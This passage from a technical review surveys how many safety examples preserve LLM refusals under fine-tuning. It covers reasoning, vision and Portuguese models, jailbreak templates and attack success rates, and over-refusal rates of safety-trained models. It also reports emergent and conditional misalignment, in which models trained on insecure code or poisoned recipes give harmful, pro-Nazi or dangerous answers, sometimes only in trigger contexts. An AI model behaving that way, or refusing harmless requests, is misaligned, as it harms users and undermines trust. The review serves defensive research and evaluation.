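HEx-PHI understates the large set's initial benefit because the standard models already refused most of its requests. On StrongREJECT, a harder test for these models, 10,000 extra examples lowered Llama's ASR from 55.2% to 9.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 53.0%, reversing 95% of the improvement. On a test built from real conversations, where higher scores are safer, the extra examples raised the score from 16.0 to 64.2, and fine-tuning lowered it to 27.0, reversing about three-quarters of the improvement. Guo and colleagues did not run these tests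 on the model with 256 examples.

The extra safety training also reduced the models' accuracy before customization began. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 68.6% in the standard model to 66.5% after 256 safety examples and 63.1% after 10,000. Its accuracy on easy science questions fell further, from 82.2% to 79.7% and 72.5%. Qwen lost less than one point on MMLU. Lambert and colleagues saw no such loss in Tülu, probably because they trained on safety and general data together, whereas Guo and colleagues trained on safety data alone.

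The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the two sets also came from different sources. The large set paired requests from PKU-SafeRLHF with refusals written by GPT-4o. The amount of training differed too. With five epochs and batches of 20, the model received about 65 weight updates on the small set and about 2,500 on the large one.

### A cleaner comparison of amounts

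Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, varied the amount of safety data from a single source. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 52,000 general conversations mixed with 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 7,774 safety examples. The requests came from BeaverTails, but the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote new answers, which avoids the problem with BeaverTails' own answers. They then fine-tuned each model on either 52,000 Alpaca examples or 16,000 dialogue summarization examples from SAMSum. In some runs, they also mixed in safety examples from Bianchi's collection, which made up 3% of the data.

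The harmfulness score here is the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI prompts that the BeaverTails moderation model classified as unsafe. The sets of 1,000 and 5,000 are random samples.

| Original safety examples | Before customization | After Alpaca | Alpaca with 3% safety data | After SAMSum | SAMSum with 3% safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 55.3% | 31.7% | 55.7% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 6.3% |
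| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 23.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

In these runs, the advantage of a larger safety set lasted through customization. The model with 7,774 safety examples scored 18 points lower than the one with 1,000 before customization, 24 points lower after Alpaca and 19 points lower after SAMSum. A 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Customization still made all the models with safety data much less safe, and after Alpaca, the model with 1,000 examples was no safer than the model with none.

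Safety data helped more during customization than before it. Mixing in 3% safety data, or roughly 480 examples for SAMSum, lowered the score of a model with no original safety training to 17.7%. The model with 7,774 original safety examples and none during customization scored 29.7%. When Hsiung and colleagues used both, the score fell to 2.7%. A customer with a well-trained model therefore still has good reason to mix in a small safety set, and that set works better when the original safety training was thorough.

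A large original safety set gave little protection against some narrow kinds of fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on just 100 Alpaca examples that all asked for lists. The harmfulness score rose to 79.0% for the model with no safety examples and to 69.7% for the one with 7,774, which was more than twice that model's score after fine-tuning on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

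### Safety data that differs from the later task

Hsiung and colleagues then asked whether some safety examples last better than others. Their hypothesis was that later training overwrites refusals most easily when the safety data resembles the task data. To measure resemblance, they ran each example through a model with no safety training and recorded its internal state at the last token of the answer. If f(z) is that state for safety example z, and T is the set of task examples, the similarity of z to the task is

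s(z) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(f(z), f(t)), summed over all t in T.

They ranked the 7,774 safety examples by this score and trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar examples and a random selection. The table gives harmfulness scores after customization without added safety data.

| Model and task | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
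| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

Protection from the least similar examples lasted best in all four cases. The paper's headline figure, 10.33 points, is the largest difference between the most and least similar sets, found with the 13-billion-parameter model on SAMSum. But a developer would otherwise use a random sample, and the least similar sets beat random samples by between one and about six points. The effect of similarity could be larger than these figures suggest, because any two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples share at least 2,226.

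The results with 1,000 examples are less consistent. For the smaller model on Alpaca, the random set scored 56.3%, worse than both the most similar set (48.3%) and the least similar set (45.3%). When the fine-tuning data consisted of 100 harmful examples, the 5,000 least similar examples (69.7%) did slightly worse than the 5,000 most similar (67.0%). The figures have no error ranges, so differences of two or three points may well be due to chance.

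This finding seems to contradict the evidence that safety examples protect best when they share the style of the task. Timing may explain the difference. If a company mixes similar safety examples into the customization data, the model learns to refuse harmful versions of the task while it learns the task itself. If the model saw those examples only before customization, the task data can overwrite the refusals. Nobody has tested both arrangements with the same examples.

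Selecting dissimilar data is hard in practice because a developer usually does not know what customers will train on. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider keep several aligned models and offer each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. They also recommend keeping safety data private so that an attacker cannot design training data to match it. But using all 7,774 examples gave better results than the best selection of 5,000 in every row of the table, by 6 to 17 points. A developer with a good collection does better to train on all of it than to discard the part that resembles one customer's task.

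## Reasoning models, images, other languages and wider misbehaviour

Nearly all the counts so far come from chat models that answer English text directly. Small safety sets can also make reasoning models, image models and a Portuguese model refuse harmful requests, but the side effects are often worse. For misbehaviour that has little to do with refusal, the number of examples that seems sufficient depends heavily on the test.

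### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its large R1 model. Most of these R1-distilled models started from versions without chat safety training, so teaching them to refuse is closer to adding safety than restoring it.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, tried to make reasoning models safer with 1,000 examples. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each, guided by a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and kinds of harm until 1,000 remained.

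They trained five R1-distilled models on this set for five epochs in batches of 128, which is about 40 weight updates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), converted from the share of answers that Llama Guard judged safe and averaged over four tests, including StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Reasoning accuracy is averaged over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model size | ASR before | ASR after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
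|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.2% | 9.7% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 54.6% | 6.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 44.3% | 5.4% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 35.5% | 4.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 31.6% | 3.9% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, which could easily be chance. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so two more mistakes on it lower the average by 1.3 points. Over-refusal was a clearer drawback, with two of the trained models refusing about 31% of harmless XSTest questions on average. Adding harmless look-alikes reduced this to about 22% but raised the ASR from 6.0% to 9.7%.

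An earlier and much larger dataset, from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), was less effective. It has 40,000 examples with chains of thought, 55% of them harmless requests. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all 40,000, its ASR was 29.4%, hardly better than the 32.9% from a random 1,000. SafeChain's filtering may partly explain this. Jiang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model answer each request five times and kept only the requests that got five safe answers, which probably removed many of the hard ones.

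Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 40,000 requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no chain of thought. This lowered ASR more than SafeChain's own answers did, but it also made the model worse at programming. ASR on StrongREJECT fell from 63.6% to 4.8%, compared with 46.6% after training on SafeChain's answers. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, compared with 39.6% after training on SafeChain's answers.

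They also lowered the ASR without any safety examples by making the model skip its chain of thought, although this removes most of the value of a reasoning model. With an empty reasoning section, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR on StrongREJECT was 0.3%. This is better evidence that the model already tended to refuse than a test that supplies the opening of a refusal, because an empty section contains no apology for the model to continue.

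If a model already has a tendency to behave safely, a handful of examples might be enough to bring it out. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average attack success rate (ASR) across JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak was 17.2% for the Qwen model and 61.7% for s1.1-7B, so the aim was to restore safety. They used three public safety datasets, each in full and cut to ten examples. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest.

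| Safety set | Examples | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 10.7% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 1.8% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 11.6% | 56.2% |

Ten examples produced most of the safety gain, as they do in chat models, but they also made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless questions. Training on the full R1-ACT set led to much less of this over-refusal, probably because the full set also teaches the model to recognize harmless requests, whereas the ten examples drawn from it contained only harmful ones. But R1-ACT's low ASR did not hold on every test. On 1,000 BeaverTails requests, scored by a different judge, 40.0% of the answers were still harmful after training on the full set.

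The full sets also cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 40.7% with STAR-1, 21.1% with R1-ACT and 18.5% with DirectRefusal. The STAR-1 paper reported almost no loss, but it used a learning rate one-fifth as high, which may well explain the difference. Increasing DirectRefusal from 100 to 600 examples cut accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. A second experiment gave 29.0% for what appears to be the same 600 examples, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

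Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning accuracy to a mismatch between safety answers written by other models and the model's own way of reasoning. They had s1.1-7B restate each chain of thought and answer in its own words before training it on them. With DirectRefusal, this raised reasoning accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7%, but also raised ASR from 0.5% to 3.7%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training gave reasoning models unstable gains and weakened their reasoning, and it recommends reinforcement learning instead.

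### Models that read images

Vision-language models answer questions about an image and a text together. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a safety dataset for these models. It contains about 2,000 safety-related examples and 1,000 harmless ones, according to *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025). The VLGuard researchers mixed the dataset into the original training data of LLaVA-v1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and also trained finished models on it. Both approaches made the models substantially safer, and helpfulness stayed about the same or improved.

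Safety training has had worse side effects on some newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21.0% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench before safety training and 95.0% after training on VLGuard. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) combined 3,000 VLGuard examples with 5,000 general ones from LLaVA's original training data. LLaVA-v1.5-7B stayed as helpful after training on this mix, but InternVL2-8B became noticeably less helpful. A company that can't obtain a model's original training data may therefore find it harder to limit the side effects.

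In *SafeCoT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on sets of 100 to 2,030 unsafe pairs of images and questions, each set mixed with an equal number of general examples. The target answers were refusals that began with a short, templated reason naming the kind of harm. They tested the model on MSSBench, which pairs each of 300 neutral questions with one image that makes it safe to answer and one that makes it unsafe. Another language model judged the answers.

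| Unsafe examples | Unsafe pairs refused | Safe pairs answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 46.2% | 91.2% |
| 200 | 44.9% | 84.8% |
| 500 | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| 1,000 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| 2,030 | 51.7% | 67.0% |

The untrained model refused so rarely that training had to instil this kind of judgement almost from scratch. The first 100 examples brought most of the gain, and the later ones mainly increased over-refusal. The best model still answered about 40% of the unsafe pairs, far more than chat models do on direct requests after similar training. MSSBench is harder because the wording of the question doesn't show whether it is unsafe to answer.

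Giving a reason made a large difference. When Ma and colleagues trained the model on 2,030 refusals that gave no reason, it refused 99.7% of the unsafe pairs but answered only 0.3% of the safe ones. The same model accepted 98.4% of ordinary requests from the general dataset it had trained on, so testing only on requests like these would have missed the problem.

### Brazilian Portuguese

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in another language. Before safety training, the 1.72-billion-parameter model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The developers wrote 1,539 refusals to 465 harmful requests, up to four for each, and mixed them with helpful answers to harmless requests and with general instructions. They needed three rounds to balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The results below come from small tests of 16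 harmful and 34 harmless requests.

| Round | Refusals | Helpful answers | General instructions | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Second | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| Third | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Increasing the amount of general data halved over-refusal, and increasing the number of helpful answers, particularly to people in a crisis, halved it again. The six runs described earlier kept the third round's refusals and helpful answers and varied only the general data. Raising the share of general data reduced over-refusal from 32.4% at a 10% share to 8.8% at 40% and 5.9% at 50%, but over-refusal rose to 11.8% at 60%. The figures given earlier for these runs were wrong; they belong to four different finished models.

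The rise at 60% is two more refusals out of 34. The model refused all 16 harmful requests at shares up to 30% and 14 or 15 at higher shares. The third round and the 50% run used almost the same mixture, but over-refusal was 11.8% in the third round and 5.9% in the 50% run, which gives an idea of how much chance affects tests this small.

In the developers' tests on larger sets, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (5.8% to 14.3%). An earlier attempt using DPO on about 28,400 preference pairs had not made the model safer, so the kind of training mattered more than the amount of data.

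Manacá's refusal training and tests were both in Portuguese, so its results don't show how many examples would preserve refusals in a multilingual model, or whether refusal examples in English would protect users writing in Portuguese. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on 1,000 examples generalized to a multilingual setting, which is encouraging for reasoning models.

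### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow flaw can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect Jan Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In 2025, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Counting refusals is a poor way to measure emergent misalignment, because the model may bring up harmful content itself in reply to an innocent question.

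At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. The most influential feature, which they named "toxic persona", is active in text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. They suggest that training on bad answers amplifies a persona the model had already learned, including that persona's other behaviours.

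This would also explain why the damage is easy to undo. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it again on secure code, in batches of four. After 35 updates, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 batches of four make 140. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

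The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also kept some of its tendency to write insecure code, since it was more likely to do so than the model repaired with secure code.

Including good examples in the training data can also prevent the problem. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, but it appeared at only 25% when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature was already more active at a 5% share, where the standard test found no misalignment.

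### Choosing good examples for prevention

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this kind of preservation on smaller open models. They mixed in harmless instructions with helpful answers, from 1% to 50% of added data. Random examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent, especially in large amounts. A KL penalty toward the original model prevented misalignment better but interfered with learning an unfamiliar arithmetic task.

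They got the best overall results by choosing examples on which aligned and misaligned models differ most. For each example d, they computed the average loss per token under the aligned model, L_aligned(d), and under several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis(d). The score is

s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d)) / (L_aligned(d) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The highest-ranked examples included many refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Refusals are the best choice for protecting against direct harmful requests, so a company worried about both problems may need two kinds of safety data.

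*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared two kinds of data added to GPT-4.1's fine-tuning set, at shares from 1% to 33% of the total. Self-reports, in which a model answers questions about itself, prevented misalignment better than ordinary harmless instructions did. A one-third share requires adding half as many examples as the original dataset contains, much more than the few percent that usually preserve refusals.

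### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar settings

A model may pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

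They found a stronger effect after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, training data with only 20% insecure code led to misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Although the helpful conversations outnumbered the insecure code four to one, they apparently taught the model to behave well only in certain contexts. The secret prefix described earlier uses the same tendency for a good purpose.

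Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, misaligned answers had almost disappeared from the standard test, and the rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

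These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's repair with 120 to 200 examples of secure code. Unlike helpful conversations, secure code covers the context where the model learned the flaw, and OpenAI's main test had no coding prompt. It would be worth running the coding prompt on a model repaired with secure code. Until someone does, a company that discovers flawed training data should include corrected examples from the same task in the repair and test the model on prompts that resemble that task.

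### Agents

Models that act as agents use tools, browse websites or run code, so their failures can do harm directly. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on harmless agent tasks also weakens their safety. In one case, it raised an agent's completion rate for harmful tasks by 28% and lowered its refusal rate by 17% on RedCode-Exec, a code-execution test.

Refusal is also a narrow measure of an agent's safety, because a legitimate request can lead to a harmful action. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, and scores safety and helpfulness separately. It concludes that safety training may survive later training for helpfulness.

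*HazardArena* (2026) describes four robot-control models trained on 1,000 safe demonstrations and, in some runs, an equal number of refusals. In a refusal, the robot starts the task, approaches the object and then returns to its resting position before doing anything dangerous. Refusals made up 50% of the data in all of those runs, so the experiment can't show whether 50 or 100 refusals would have been enough. No published test seems to vary the number of safety examples for agents, as researchers have done for chat models.

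## Testing whether the amount was enough

Published counts of safety examples come from other models, tasks and settings, so a company has to test its own fine-tuned model to find out whether it used enough. A badly designed test can make almost any amount look sufficient.

### What zero failures in 330 requests means

Several of the repairs described earlier cut the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI to 0%, with no harmful answer to any of its 330 requests. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in 330 independent requests is (1 − p)³³⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.9%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only failure rates above about 0.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives approximately the same limit. HEx-PHI has only 30 requests in each category, so a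 perfect score on malware is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% in that category.

Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a month and one in a thousand is harmful. If it failed on 0.9% of the harmful requests, it would give nine harmful answers a month, and a service a hundred times larger would give 900. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 test requests without a failure. Asking 600 requests five times each would not be equivalent, because the answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

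The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will send. HEx-PHI is a list of direct requests in English, so the 0.9% limit does not cover jailbreaks, other languages or harmful requests that look like the company's own task.

Small differences between models are hard to detect for the same reason. If two models have ASRs of 3% and 5% on separate samples of 330 requests, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about three points. A test of that size can show that 200 safety examples are better than none, but it often can't distinguish the effect of 200 examples from that of 400.

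### Low averages and requests that still work

A low ASR can also hide how many harmful requests a persistent user could get answered. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a reasoning model to learn safety from itself. ThinkSafe trains the model on safe answers it wrote beforehand. The paper's own method, OPSA, has the model write new answers during training and corrects each token toward the predictions of a frozen copy of the model with a safety instruction in its prompt.

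They tested both versions of Qwen3-8B on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mean ASR over all attempts | Requests answered harmfully at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 31.5% | 100% |
| ThinkSafe | 1.40% | 90.6% |
| OPSA | 0.70% | 61.6% |

The mean ASR was half as high with OPSA as with ThinkSafe, but the share of requests that at least one template unlocked was only about a third lower. The two measures can differ this much because there were many templates. If each request is unlocked by only one of 100 templates, the mean ASR is 1%, but an attacker who tries them all can get every request answered.

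The mean applies to a user who tries one template at random, and the other column applies to a user who tries them all. The second figure matters a lot for a public assistant, because anyone who finds a working template can share it. The results also depend on the attack. Against PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request after each failure, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B: the OPSA model answered 15.7% of requests at least once, compared with 13.8% for ThinkSafe.

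### Limiting how many safe answers get worse

Averages can mislead during training as well. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose chance-constrained fine-tuning, which limits the share of safety examples that fine-tuning may damage. For safety example i, with request xᵢ and safe answer yᵢ, they define the degradation as

Δᵢ = log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ₀) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where θ₀ is the aligned checkpoint and θ the model during fine-tuning. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer is about 90% as likely as it was, and a degradation of 1 means that it is 37% as likely.

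Suppose that 90 of 100 safety examples are unchanged and ten have a degradation of 1. The average is only 0.1, so a limit on the average might allow it. Entesari and Fazlyab instead require

(number of examples with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α.

They set τ to 0.1 and α to 0.05, so at most 250 of their 5,000 safety examples may degrade by more than 0.1. The ten damaged examples in 100 would exceed this 5% limit.

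A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The method therefore replaces each example's contribution to the count with max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), which is never smaller than the original contribution of 0 or 1. In the main experiments β is 10 and τ is 0.1, so the expression simplifies to 10Δᵢ for examples that got worse and 0 for the rest. The method thus ends up limiting the average degradation to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Meeting this limit guarantees that the 5% limit is also met, and easy examples that improve can't offset the ones that get worse.

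At each training step, the method checks this limit on a batch of ten safety examples. If the task update would break the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the update within it, much as SafeGrad removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety. The guarantee is only approximate because each check uses just ten examples.

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three released instruct models on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labelled safe, and used these as their aligned checkpoints. They then fine-tuned each one for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows the results when the other half were school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each model answered 700 BeaverTails requests, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers that the BeaverTails moderation model flagged. The fine-tuned results are averages over three seeds.

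| Version | Qwen3.5-4B: harmful / accuracy | Qwen3.5-9B: harmful / accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% |
| Aligned checkpoint | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the constraint | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

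The constraint kept every harmful score within about one point of the aligned checkpoint's, even when half the data was harmful. But those checkpoints already gave flagged answers to between 35% and 79% of requests, and two of them were less safe than the released models, probably because of the BeaverTails answers. Like KL matching, the constraint preserves the checkpoint's faults. With the constraint, Qwen3.5-4B also reached less than half the accuracy it did without a defence.

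The constraint also did not always keep the worst answers from becoming more harmful. When Qwen3.5-9B was fine-tuned with it to classify film reviews, a tenth of the model's answers had a harm probability above 0.836, compared with 0.781 for the checkpoint.

A company can use the measure without the training method. It can compute Δᵢ on a few hundred safety examples that it kept out of training and count how many got much worse. This is a quick first check because it needs no generated answers and no judge. It can't replace a test of real answers, because a model may refuse in words other than those in yᵢ.

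### Judges, seeds and models

The automated judges behind most published ASRs can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain direct requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of these harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.

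On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. The answers in this subset were unusually hard to judge because the first judge had already filtered out most plain refusals. The same judges would look much more accurate on an ordinary test full of clear refusals. Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge did not flag, so the results do not show how many harmful answers it missed.

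A company can correct its own figures by having people read some of the answers. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 330 answers as harmful, an ASR of 6.1%, and a reader finds that only 12 of the 20 are. The corrected ASR is 3.6%. If the reader also checks 50 of the 310 unflagged answers and finds one harmful, the judge has probably missed about six of the 310, which raises the estimate to about 5.5%. The company should repeat this check for each version of the model, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes and may change the judge's error rate.

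Randomness in training and sampling also affects test results. Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied even when they tested the same model repeatedly, and that this variation grew after fine-tuning. When prompted for abuse aimed at Asian students, one of their fine-tuned models produced a rebuke to the user on one try and racist remarks on another. The researchers recommend testing at every sampling setting that users can choose. For their Llama models, raising the temperature from zero to 0.7, which makes answers more random, increased average harmfulness.

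Three training runs give only a rough idea of this variation. If their ASRs are 2%, 4% and 6%, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends from below zero to about 9%.

Many of the models studied date from 2023 or 2024. Newer and larger models have had different safety training and may need more or fewer safety examples, so the published amounts are useful mainly as starting points for a company's own tests.

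### Auditing and repairing with SafeTune

SafeTune, the software library mentioned earlier for its medical example, runs many of these checks in one place. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. It scores a model on seven sets of harmful requests, reports the average refusal rate, and measures over-refusal and task ability separately. It also includes methods that patch the weights, protect the model during training, train it to unlearn harmful behaviour, or adjust its internal states while it answers.

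In a demonstration with four models and up to five kinds of harmless data, 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. The kind of data did not predict the damage well. Training on code lowered the average refusal rate by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The same model could also look well protected on one test and poorly protected on another. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Each result comes from a single training run.

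A company also needs tests from its own field, as a finance example shows. After fine-tuning on 1,035 loan decisions, a credit-risk model's refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on adversarial prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the model raised its general refusal rate to 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its fair-lending answers still used protected traits. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so that test probably had only 24 prompts.

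Repair also needs calibration. In the medical example, Seth and colleagues patched the weights with a safety vector. At full strength, the patch cut the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 13.5% and severely damaged the model's medical accuracy. SafeMerge, which patches only selected layers, took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0% while leaving medical accuracy intact, but this was still below the original model's 87.0%. The library's licence allows free use for research, evaluation and audits but not commercial exploitation, so a company may need a separate licence.

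### What hosted services check

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service get some testing from the provider. According to its guide, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model for safety in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail. It tells customers which categories failed and, for ideas about additional training data, refers them to its Model Spec, a document of rules and examples for model behaviour. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. The guide does not include a recommended number of safety examples.

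These checks will soon apply to few new projects. According to OpenAI's timeline, existing customers can start fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on January 14. OpenAI also plans to close its own evaluation tools on November 30, 2026, and recommends that customers move to Promptfoo.

According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, Azure screened training data for types of harm such as violence and self-harm, and the job failed if it found content above a set severity. Azure also tested the trained model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it. This second check is more relevant to accidental damage, because harmless data would pass the first. A UK AI Security Institute study, *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025),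 found that such screening has limits against deliberate misuse.

The result of a provider's safety check can also change over time. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Customers who run their own tests should clear them with the provider first, because test prompts can get an account flagged. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning while they were testing a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, almost certainly because of the test prompts.

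### A test plan for 8,000 support dialogues

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an open 8-billion-parameter chat model on 8,000 customer support dialogues, all harmless. It sets 500 aside to test task quality and trains on the other 7,500. It then prepares three more test sets, none of which overlaps with the safety examples used in training:

- 300 harmful requests for choosing the amount of safety data, half of them direct and half written as support queries, such as a customer who wants to get into an ex-partner's account.
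- 500 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program or close a dead relative's account.
- 1,000 new harmful requests, in the same proportions as the 300, for a single final test.

The company tests the original model first so that it can tell damage caused by fine-tuning from weaknesses that were already there. It then trains models with 0, 75, 225 and 750 refusals added to the 7,500 dialogues, or 0%, 1%, 3% and 9% of the mix. It trains three models at each amount, with different seeds and randomly chosen refusals, and uses the same learning rate and number of weight updates for all twelve runs.

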